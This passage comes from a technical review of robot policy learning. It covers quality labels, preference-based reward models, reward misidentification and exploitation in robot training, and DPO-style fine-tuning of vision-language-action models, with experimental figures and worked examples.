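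These tests measured success and speed, always with quality set to 5 and mistakes set to false. A fold counted as a success if it was neat and on the pile, and a box if it had no major damage. The results are good evidence that labels help a robot work well and fast, but they give little indication of what happens when a user wants something else, such as a slower and gentler fold.

Tests outside the company have found smaller gains. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) added π0.7-style quality tags to 5,000 simulated human demonstrations, trained three openly available VLAs on them, then fine-tuned each on 24 new tasks. The tags raised the success rate of π0.5 from 57.4% to 58.0%, of X-VLA from 25.8% to 27.8% and of the small SmolVLA from 5.1% to 8.8%. Across repeated training runs with different random seeds, the tagged models did better in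 six of nine comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. For X-VLA, deleting the worst half of the data worked better than tagging it. On a real arm, pre-training on simulated demonstrations raised success from 9.6% to 31.7%, and adding tags raised it to 32.5%, which is two more successes in 240 attempts.

Yan and colleagues used computed scores instead of human ratings. They scored each run by the share of its moments in which the robot made progress towards the goal, then divided the runs into five equal groups by score. Across 50 runs, the scores had a correlation of only 0.53 with the judgements of people who marked unproductive stretches. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may undervalue necessary preparation and recovery. Their data came entirely from human demonstrations, so it probably contained fewer outright failures than π0.7's and smaller differences in quality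 for the labels to mark.

They also found that developers should keep the tags when they fine-tune. On average, models did better when every fine-tuning demonstration carried the tag "Quality: 5" than when none carried a tag. A tag that never changes can't distinguish one demonstration from another, so it may help simply by keeping the prompt in the format the model was trained on.

### How new the new tasks were

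Ai and colleagues make two strong claims about generalisation. The first is that π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of heavy UR5e arms although they had collected no laundry data on that robot. With the help of subgoal images, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. For comparison, ten of their best operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience, each made three attempts to fold a shirt on the UR5e by remote control. They had never done this before and had no chance to warm up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% against 85.6%. A success rate based on 30 attempts could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. Matching experienced operators on an unfamiliar robot is impressive, but they might outperform the model after a morning's practice.

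The second claim is that π0.7 can do tasks that nobody deliberately collected data for, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only the overall instruction, the robot made some progress but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a 5% success rate on the air fryer task without guidance and 95% with it.

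The dispute is over whether the air fryer was really new. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two recordings from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some from the public DROID dataset. They consider these quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that in the DROID recordings, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to the same task with a different object. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question was in the training text.

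Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen in so large a dataset. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that a user doesn't care where a skill came from. One of their experiments suggests that the related recordings matter a great deal. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks badly hurt performance on short new tasks, while removing a random 20% did not.

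The shirt result is easier to accept than the air fryer result, because the developers know which robot made each recording. The air fryer result looks more like the reuse of close examples, and the search may have missed others. Exame adds that outsiders have trouble checking these results, since robotics lacks widely accepted benchmarks and the company compared π0.7 with its own earlier models. Even by Ai and colleagues' figures, success falls from over 90% on many familiar tasks to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. A user who wants an unfamiliar task done in a particular manner asks more of the model, which must also apply a style it learned elsewhere.

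### Carrying labels over to a new task

A customer who fine-tunes a model usually has recordings that aren't labelled with how the task was done, and fine-tuning on them can remove the control that the model learned from earlier labels. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in simulation in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. They trained a policy on tasks labelled with phrases such as "grasp low" and "grasp high". When they gave it a new object to pick up, it grasped at the requested height 88% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on 100 unlabelled demonstrations of the new task, that fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

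Self-Labeled Preference Transfer uses the model itself to write the missing labels. In the first stage, a single vision-language model learns from the labelled tasks both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise the preference shown in a demonstration. For recognition, it receives three frames of a recording, the gripper's position in each, and a question such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?". Training minimises the action error plus half the recognition error.

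In the second stage, Hong and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and have it label the new task's demonstrations. They add each label to the instruction ("Preference: grasp low") and fine-tune the policy on the labelled demonstrations. Freezing the copy stops fine-tuning from changing the labels. Only the policy runs on the robot, so the method adds no delay.

The tests covered five preferences: grasp height, release height, distance from an obstacle, side or top grasp, and placement in the centre or corner. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly, while a similar vision-language model without this training got 51.8%. Policies fine-tuned with these labels followed 83.8% of requests, compared with 59.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and completed the task about as often (89.2% and 88.0%).

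On a real robot arm, the method transferred the choice between a near and far path from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl, and the choice between a direct and bank shot from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning.

For two of the simulated preferences, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy on the same 100 demonstrations and varied only the labels:

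| Labels on the new demonstrations | Placement: task done | Placement: request followed | Grasp height: task done | Grasp height: request followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 67% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| None | 69% | 52% | 95% | 50% |
| The recogniser's labels, shuffled | 66% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| The recogniser's labels | 86% | 83% | 95% | 90% |
| Correct labels | 84% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

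In the shuffled-label control, the prompts contained the same phrases in the same proportions, but attached to the wrong demonstrations. The robot followed requests no better than chance, so the benefit must come from matching each phrase to the behaviour it describes.

Some of the gap between the last two rows may be variation between training runs. The recogniser labelled every grasp-height demonstration correctly, so the two policies trained on identical labels, yet one followed 96% of requests and the other 90%. Differences of six points may therefore be just variation between runs. The 15-point gap on placement is probably partly due to labelling errors, because one label in ten was wrong there.

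The unlabelled policy also grasped and delivered the object in 95% of grasp-height runs. Mixing styles without labels left it unable to follow requests but still able to do the task, presumably because a low grasp and a high grasp both work and neither interferes with the next movement. Mixing is worse for the bag handover because its two styles fail when combined.

### Requests that labels cannot support

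A user can ask only for qualities that somebody labelled. π0.7 has no label for gentleness, and even its speed label is too coarse for some uses. At 50 Hz, a three-second handover takes 150 steps and a four-second one takes 200, so both fall into the same 500-step bin and the model cannot learn the difference. Hong and colleagues' policy is also limited to a fixed list of phrases, and the recogniser must choose one of two answers even if neither fits.

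Developers can add labels with little effort by computing them. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes prompts that include the length of the run, how jerky each five-step segment of motion is, and whether the run succeeded. However, every recording in that training source was a success, so the success field is always "true" and a policy cannot learn from it to tell success from failure.

A single quality score can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose two people share the scoring of the 100 bag handovers, and each gets 35 squeezes and 15 edge grips. One values speed and gives 5 to the squeezes and 3 to the edge grips, while the other values care and reverses the scores. The recordings scored 5 are then 35 squeezes and 15 edge grips, the same 70/30 mixture as the whole dataset. A prompt asking for quality 5 would not change how often the robot uses each grip.

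In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving each run a separate score for each quality that people come up with themselves, such as speed or carefulness, and putting all the scores in the prompt.

As with the table-clearing instructions, a request can also fail when the images already give the answer away. *APT* (2026) puts a limit on what the text can contribute:

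I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the images v are known, the text ℓ can add no more information about the action a than the uncertainty that remains about the text. The same bound applies to labels that describe how a task was done. If one kitchen supplied only careful recordings and another only hurried ones, the image of the kitchen would predict the label perfectly. The bound would then be zero, and a model that ignored the label would fit the data as well as one that used it. Someone who asked for care in the second kitchen might get hurried work. If 5% of the recordings in each kitchen showed the other style, the label could contribute at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Developers who want a label to affect the robot's actions should therefore record both styles in the same places.

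It is less certain that a policy can combine behaviours in ways that nobody recorded. In one simulated test, Torne and colleagues used data in which the robot put a nut on the left peg quickly and on the right peg slowly, then asked the policy to put it on the right peg quickly. They report that their policy can combine behaviours in ways absent from its data. Hong and colleagues' policy followed two preferences at once in 93.8% of runs, but its training data contained all four combinations, and they leave unseen combinations to future work.

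## Collecting human comparisons and learning a reward from them

People provided the quality scores in π0.7's prompt, and they would have to keep scoring for as long as the robot produces new runs. A reward model reduces this work because it learns from a limited number of human judgements and can then score any number of new runs. Those scores can guide reinforcement learning, sort runs into preferred and rejected ones for fine-tuning, or go into the prompt as labels. They help only if the developer asked people a useful question and the model learned what the answers meant.

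### What to ask people

The simplest question to ask a person is whether the run succeeded. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used this feedback to train a small robot arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling open a drawer. A person watched each attempt and gave it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over 20 test runs per task, the success rate rose from 5% to 75% with the monkey and from 10% to 90% with the drawer. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person judged at least 86 attempts per task.

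When a robot nearly always fails, yes-or-no success ratings are nearly all "no" and teach it little. Scores for partial progress help. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that robots learned considerably faster from reward models trained to predict progress on a five-point scale than from ones trained to predict success. Neither kind of score covers how the robot does the task unless the developer tells raters to judge that.

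Comparisons work better for judging how a robot does a task, since they need no scale. However, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that one comparison provides at most one bit of information, so many explanations for the choice remain possible. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reviews several ways of getting more from each answer. Letting people reply "about the same" reduced the number of questions needed and made them easier to answer. Other interfaces let people say how strongly they prefer a run, or whether they want more or less of a quality such as speed. In another method, people say in their own words what to change about a run. This was almost twice as fast as comparing pairs, since they watch only one run.

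A developer can also get the score from a vision-language model. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained one with eight billion parameters, RoboReward 8B, and used its scores in place of the human labels on the same two tasks. The success rate reached 50% with the monkey and 80% with the drawer. With scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robot scenes, the rates were only 10% and 45%.

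| Feedback | What the person does | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label | Watches one run, answers yes or no | Whether the run met a fixed standard | Differences among failures, and the manner of the run unless the standard covers it |
| Rating, such as 1 to 5 | Watches one run, picks a number | How far the robot got, or how good the run was | Which quality earned the number |
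| Overall comparison | Watches two runs, picks one | Which run the person would rather have | Why, by how much, and whether either run was acceptable |
| Comparison with a reason | Picks one of two runs, adds a short sentence | Which feature decided the choice | Features the person did not mention |
| Comparison by named quality | Watches two runs, answers several questions | Trade-offs, such as faster but rougher | How much each quality matters to the person |
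| Correction in words | Watches one run, says what to change | The direction of a change the person chose | The size of the change |
| Score from a vision-language model | Nothing per run, but should check a sample | Whatever the images and instruction show | Anything the cameras miss |

To train RoboReward, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues needed examples of failure, which are scarce because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. They created failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Without these two methods, the average error of a smaller version rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

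Even RoboReward 8B, the most accurate of 22 models tested in January 2026, was off by an average of 0.67 points on 2,831 examples that people had checked. Errors also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one laboratory's recordings and by 1.37 on another's. Newer models are probably more accurate, but developers should still check a model's scores on a sample of recordings from their own robot.

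### Teaching the vision encoder which runs look alike

An ordinary reward model must use the same few comparisons to learn both which parts of the image matter and how to score them. Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), the method in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses all the human labels to teach the vision encoder which parts matter.

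The person ranks three videos of the same task from best to worst. Call them A, B and C. RAPL interprets the ranking as a judgement of similarity: in the respects this person cares about, B is more like A than C is. A pre-trained encoder turns every frame into a short list of numbers, called features. To measure the distance d between two videos, RAPL pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch between features is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. Training then adjusts the encoder to make the person's rankings as probable as possible under a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

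P(B is closer to A than C is) = e^(−d(A,B)) / (e^(−d(A,B)) + e^(−d(A,C)))

Suppose A is a handover with an edge grip, B an edge grip that slips a little, and C a squeeze. The arm, the table and the bag fill most of every image, so an untrained encoder might put B and C at the same distance from A. The formula then gives 50%. If training lowers d(A,B) to 0.5 and raises d(A,C) to 2.5, the formula gives 88%.

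After that, scoring a new run takes no human input. The reward for each frame is the negative of its mismatch with the frames of a preferred video, so a run scores well if it looks like a preferred one in the features that matter. The matching ignores frame order, so a video played backwards would get the same total score. This could be a problem for tasks where direction matters, such as picking up a cup rather than putting it down.

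In a simulated task where the person wanted objects pushed together as a group, a robot trained on a reward that RAPL learned from 150 rankings succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as one trained on the true reward. When an ordinary reward model learned from the same rankings, the robot succeeded at most about 10% of the time. With only 25 rankings, the robot trained with RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time. A program generated these rankings from a known reward, so they were cleaner than a person's would be.

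For each of three tasks on a real robot, Tian and colleagues trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad ways of doing the task, then asked a user to rank 20 sets of the policy's runs. They learned a reward from these rankings, used it to produce 200 synthetic rankings, and fine-tuned the policy directly on the synthetic ones. In each of 15 arrangements of the objects, the robot sampled 100 motion plans, sorted them into four groups and carried out the most likely one. The user judged each result good or bad, and the table shows the share judged good.

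| Task and preferred manner | Before fine-tuning | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Ordinary reward, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward, 60 rankings | No reward model, 100 human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup: lift it by the handle, without touching the inside | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork: hold the handle and place it gently in the bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips: hold the bag by its edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

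Averaged over the tasks, RAPL and the reward learned from 100 human rankings both score 0.67. An ordinary reward model trained on 20 rankings, as many as RAPL uses, scores 0.27, the same as no fine-tuning. With 15 attempts, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two runs, so the table can't show whether RAPL is better or worse than using 100 rankings. RAPL's advantage over the 20-ranking model is much clearer.

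Tian and colleagues say that RAPL needs a fifth of the human data, which matches comparing 20 rankings with 100. In slides on the same work, Tian says a tenth, presumably by comparing 20 rankings with the 200 synthetic ones. A fifth is better supported, because the experiments did not include a policy trained on 200 human rankings. Either way, the saving matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

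The 200 synthetic rankings contain no new human opinion, so if the encoder misread the original 20, the mistake would spread to all 200. The test also covered only the most likely plan, so a robot that picks a plan at random might still occasionally crush the bag. The policy was small and trained on a single task, so it is unclear how well 20 rankings would work for a VLA.

### Comparing runs on named qualities

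RAPL uses a single ranking that covers everything the person cares about, which is a problem when one good quality comes at the expense of another. Suppose every pair of handovers shown to a person has one quick run that squeezes the bag and one slow run that holds it by the edges. The person is in a hurry and picks the quick run in 70 of 100 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the quick runs a reward about 0.85 higher, but the answers do not show whether the person preferred them for their speed or their firm grip.

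| Run | Score if quicker is better | Score if firmer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Quick squeeze (shown) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Slow edge grip (shown) | 0 | 0 |
| Quick edge grip (never shown) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Slow squeeze (never shown) | 0 | 0.85 |

Both explanations fit all 100 answers equally well. If the model learns to reward firmness, it will rate the slow squeeze that nobody wants above the quick edge grip that the person would like best.

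Asking about each quality separately makes this mistake less likely. Suppose the quick run wins 95 of 100 comparisons on speed and the slow run wins 90 of 100 on gentleness. The quick run then scores 2.9 higher on speed and 2.2 lower on gentleness, so the squeeze now counts against it. But every gentle run in these pairs was also slow, so the model could still learn to score gentleness by how long a run took, and it would then mark down a quick edge grip. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which both runs take equally long.

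Torne and colleagues built a full training method around separate questions, Freeform Preference Learning, which they published in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Annotators watch two runs side by side and say which was better on each quality, or that they were equal. In a toast-plating task, annotators named the qualities themselves. They compared 295 pairs and gave about 1,477 judgements under 41 different names, which fell into six topics such as hygiene and speed. For the other real tasks, the researchers fixed the list in advance.
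2. A single reward model, based on the four-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen 3.5 VL, learns to score runs on all the qualities. It receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" and images from the run, and outputs a number at each time step. The sum is the run's score on that quality. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately and ignores pairs that the annotator called equal. Because the name of the quality is part of the input, judgements labelled "fast" can also help the model score "speed".
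3. The researchers pick a list of representative qualities and score every run on each of them. They rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and write them into the prompt next to the instruction, for example "fold the shorts, ... Fast: 1.2, Smooth: 1.2".
4. They fine-tune π0.5 to copy all the runs, good and bad, with these prompts. As with π0.7's labels, the model learns which movements go with which scores.
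5. At run time, the user writes the scores they want into the prompt. They can ask for a fast and gentle run, or trade one for the other, without any retraining.

The researchers can then record new runs with the improved policy, collect more comparisons and train again. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators judged whether each fold happened. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

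The table gives success rates on the four real tasks, with 20 runs per task for each method.

| Method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Copying the demonstrations and successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Reward from overall comparisons, with a similar number of labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
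| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The headline gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) covers only these four tasks, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the two simulated tasks as well. The cube task also favours the new method because its qualities included "orange bowl" and "blue bowl". With the new method, the user could request a bowl through the scores, while the other methods had no way to receive the request and placed the cube almost at random. Without that task, the gain is still large, at 33 points.

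In the toast task, an overall label doesn't record what was good or bad about each run. One run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators who had to choose between such runs gave 1,492 overall labels, and the policy trained on them succeeded in 10% of attempts. Success labels were not an adequate substitute, since policies trained on them in the table-setting task put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

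The simulated results are more mixed. In a task that involved placing two objects in the right order without dropping them, Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time, versus 79% for overall comparisons, but this gap was smaller than the uncertainty over three training runs. On the nut-and-pegs task described earlier, it placed the nut on the right peg in 253 time steps, while the other methods took 334 to 406. The policies worked from exact object positions, and the reward model had a separate output for each quality, so the tests don't show how well the method handles images or qualities described in words.

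Collecting several answers per pair was about 1.85 times faster per label than collecting one, because a single viewing covers them all. But an annotator who gives five answers spends roughly 2.7 times as long on each pair as one who gives a single overall answer. The user also has to guess at run time which target scores the robot can reach.

### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still have learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) showed this in simulation with 52,326 comparisons per task. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. The reward model picked the better run in 97.6% of new pairs, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Nearly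 all the runs in the comparisons approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving the spoon further back was always better, and the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head. In an itch-scratching task, a robot trained on a reward model with 92.8% accuracy succeeded 1.3% of the time.

Testing on more pairs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because those runs also approached from the front. Tien and colleagues found it by scoring the finished policies with the learned reward, which gave the bad feeding policy 277 points and the good one 124. So the reward was at fault, and the policy training had worked as intended. They also found that inconsistent answers and irrelevant inputs made such errors worse.

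A reward learned from images can depend on the robot's appearance. Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most influenced their reward models. The ordinary model relied on the arm and the background, and doubling its data from 150 to 300 rankings shifted it only slightly towards the objects. RAPL relied on the objects and their goal location. Its reward also transferred from one make of robot arm to another, whereas an ordinary reward transferred poorly.

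Developers can test for such shortcuts by changing a feature that should not affect the preference. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated comparisons in which the robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and for each task the larger cube always had the same colour. When they swapped the colours, an ordinary image-based model's accuracy on the picking task fell from 83% to 17%, far worse than guessing, because the model was choosing by colour.

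Adding a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", raised the accuracy after the swap to 71%, and to 96% when the model trained on four tasks instead of two. The method turns the reason into a direction in the model's feature space. Training makes the part of a run's features along this direction explain the choice, and pushes the rest to contribute equally to both runs. In a version without images, attaching reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons gave 78% accuracy on the picking task, against 54% without any reasons. A program wrote all the answers and reasons in these tests, and people may give vaguer reasons or leave out the one that mattered.

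### Rewards that training exploits

Training pushes a policy towards whatever earns a high score, including runs that the reward model scores too generously. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using scores from an unmodified vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task because the model kept rewarding it before it had finished. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can also change the score a model gives the same run.

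The nut failure is easy to notice because real success never rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that a developer tracking only the success rate would miss. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a published reward model called Robometer that estimates from images whether a task is complete. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the robot on the simulator's exact record of the task instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. On a real arm, the policy trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 attempts, up from 8.3% before training.

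Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test because it was good at telling successes from failures overall. Most failures made little progress, and Robometer correctly scored them low. But opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and Robometer gave those runs an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the 0.32 for all runs.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that limits how far a policy can move from its starting point:

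new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting behavior. The starting policy had 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-drawer runs, and the average scores imply that the remaining 68.7% of runs scored about 0.18 on average. If every run earned the average for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer runs to about 23%, while other failures would fall to 47%. Wrong-drawer runs would increase even though they score slightly below successes, because they score much higher than the other failures.

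This suggests a check before training. The developer runs the starting policy 120 to 512 times, sorts the runs into successes, wrong-object runs and other failures, and scores them all. If a wrong-object run could replace any other run, as in the drawer task, it is a warning sign when wrong-object runs score above the overall average. In a cube-stacking task, the robot chose between two positions, so the scores of wrong stacks were compared with those of correct stacks. The check predicted the effect of training correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, it predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and training raised the rate from 20% to 69% of runs.

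Training more cautiously only slowed the problem, but changing the reward fixed it. After each simulated run, Luo and colleagues returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place, then rendered new images and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward, and wrong-drawer runs rose by only 1.9 points. This fix requires a simulator during training, but its benefit carried over to the real arm.

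Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better robots, with a correlation of 0.83, and concluded that accuracy on held-out runs is a good guide. However, in Luo and colleagues' drawer test, Lee and Wagenmaker's model, RoboReward 8B, gave wrong-drawer runs and successes the same average score, 0.95, and training on it made both kinds of run more common. Accuracy may well be useful for choosing between reward models, but it can hide a serious error about one type of run.

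The same thing could happen with how the robot does a task. A bag that arrives crushed looks much like one that arrives whole, so it would probably score far above a bag that the robot dropped. Training would then replace drops with deliveries, some whole and some crushed, and the delivery rate would go up. To catch this, the developer would have to count crushed bags separately, which might mean opening them.

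### Whose judgements the reward reflects

Most reward models treat all answers as if one person had given them, so when raters disagree, the result depends on how many questions each of them answered. Suppose one rater prefers quick handovers 90% of the time and another prefers gentle ones 90% of the time. If they judged equal numbers of pairs, their preferences would cancel out. But if the first rater judges 160 pairs and the second 40, quick handovers win 148 of 200 comparisons, the reward favours them by about 1.0, and the robot will hurry for everyone.

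Asking raters to compare named qualities reduces the conflict. Both raters can agree on which handover was quicker and which was gentler, and each can later ask the robot for the mix they want. "Quality of plating" and "hygiene" are harder to agree on, since people may mean different things by those words. Bıyık describes a statistical alternative that models several kinds of rater and learns a separate reward for each. This avoids an average that suits nobody, but someone still has to decide which reward the robot should follow.

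Disagreement is easy to measure if several people judge the same pairs, but the main experiments give little information about it. Torne and colleagues do not report how many people compared the runs or how often they agreed. In Tian and colleagues' real-world tests, the human feedback came from the end user whose preferences the robot was meant to match. Programs generated the comparisons in the studies by Hwang and colleagues and by Tien and colleagues. These experiments show that a reward can capture a consistent set of preferences. How well one reward can serve a household or a factory shift, where people's preferences may differ, is still largely untested.

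People who never label anything have no influence on the reward. Torne and colleagues mention that a good reward for table setting should include the comfort of people nearby, such as not having a knife pointed at them, but the qualities they used for that task were placement, formality, smoothness, carefulness, speed and damage. A person sitting at the table might have put comfort first.

### Gathering enough varied feedback

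Developers could save a lot of labelling by asking more informative questions. In Bıyık's work, the robot picks the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the person's preferences, which made learning about ten times as data-efficient as with earlier methods. Computing the best question each time is slow, so Bıyık's group also developed a way to choose a varied batch of questions at once. None of these studies tested whether such methods work as well for reward models the size of Freeform Preference Learning's, where uncertainty is harder to calculate.

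The available runs also limit variety. If the robot never makes a quick edge grip, no rater can prefer one, and the comparisons cannot separate speed from force. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves helps, as it did with the shorts, but a policy that has settled on one style will keep producing similar pairs. Developers could record the missing combinations, though this would take more remote operation.

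*How to Peel with a Knife* describes a robot that senses force as it peels and improves through a reward learned from people's judgements of the peel. People can easily inspect a peel afterwards, but judging the handover of a bag might require asking the recipient how it felt.

The amount of feedback is the hardest part to scale. Freeform Preference Learning used 1,109 pairs for its four real tasks, or about 277 per task. At that rate, a thousand tasks would need about 277,000 pairs, before counting different robots or asking several people about each pair. Reusing preferences across tasks would reduce this, but the evidence so far is modest. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward on preferences with reasons attached from three simulated tasks, then tested it on a fourth. The reward predicted the preferred run in up to 66% of pairs, compared with 55% for an ordinary reward and 50% for guessing.

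## Fine-tuning the robot policy directly on preferred and rejected runs

After learning a reward from comparisons, a developer still has to train the policy on it, and the policy can learn to exploit the reward's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced for language models in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It takes pairs of runs, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the policy to make the preferred run more likely relative to the rejected one. The robot makes no new attempts during training, which avoids much of the cost and damage of learning by trial and error.

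### The loss for a pair of runs

The derivation starts from the objective that reinforcement learning with a reward model would use:

maximise: average reward of the policy's runs − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, called the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. By the formula from the drawer-opening example, the best policy gives each run ζ its old probability times e^(r(ζ)/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

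r(ζ) = β log(π_θ(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) + β log Z

This means a developer can work out the reward a policy implies just by comparing its probabilities with the reference's. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred run w and a rejected run l:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π_θ(w) − log π_ref(w)) − (log π_θ(l) − log π_ref(l))])

The first bracket is the change in the preferred run's log-probability since fine-tuning began, and the second is the same change for the rejected run. Z cancels because both runs start from the same scene and instruction. A run's log-probability is the sum over its steps of log π(a_t | o_t), the log-probability of each action given what the robot observed.

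Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both brackets are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of each action in a 100-step preferred run by 0.03 and lowers that of each action in a 100-step rejected run by 0.02. The brackets become +3 and −2, the gap between them is 5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. A gap of 20 gives a loss of 0.13. The loss never reaches zero, so if raters always agree, training will keep widening the gap until the developer stops it.

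The best policy depends heavily on β. Suppose raters choose the edge grip over the squeeze 88 times in 100, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and the reference uses the edge grip 30% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy uses it 76% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of the edge grip rise by a factor of e^20 and the squeeze practically disappears, even though raters preferred it 12% of the time.

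### GRAPE and its automatic pairs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, brought this loss to VLAs. They used OpenVLA, whose action tokens come with the probabilities that the formula needs. No person ranked the runs. A vision-language model split each task into stages such as grasping, moving and placing, other vision models located key points on the objects, and GPT-4o wrote cost functions for each stage, for example for collisions or for the length of the path. The robot tried each task five times, and a program scored every run:

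score = 0.01 × log-probability of the run + 0.01 × stage score + 2 if the run succeeded

The stage score is the product of e^(−cost) over the stages. The researchers paired the best and worst of the five runs. On a real arm, they collected 75 runs across 15 tasks and built a preference set of 30 from them. After training on the pairs, they could repeat the process with new runs from the improved policy, but in simulation nearly all the gain came in the first round (43.1% success, then 44.8% and 44.9%).

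The tuned model succeeded in 50.3% of 300 real-world attempts across 30 tasks, compared with 32.3% for OpenVLA with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.3% for a version of DPO that used a preference at each step.

Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights so that the three parts of the score would count about equally. This seems inconsistent with the formula. Unless a cost is negative, the stage score cannot exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.01, while success adds 2. Removing the stage score still lowered simulated success from 43.1% to 36.8%.

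*GRAPE* also trained versions with stricter thresholds for collisions or path length. This part of the paper most directly concerns how the robot performs a task. The table gives the real-robot results.

| Version | Runs with a collision | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Tuned for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |
| Tuned for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
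| Tuned for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |

The safety and efficiency versions each improved on what their rankings favoured, but succeeded somewhat less often as a result. The completion version also collided less, by about 15 percentage points, without a stricter collision threshold, so only the remaining 9 points of the safety version's improvement look like an effect of preferring safe runs. The safety version still collided in three runs out of ten, which is far from respecting a safety limit.

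### Competence and taste

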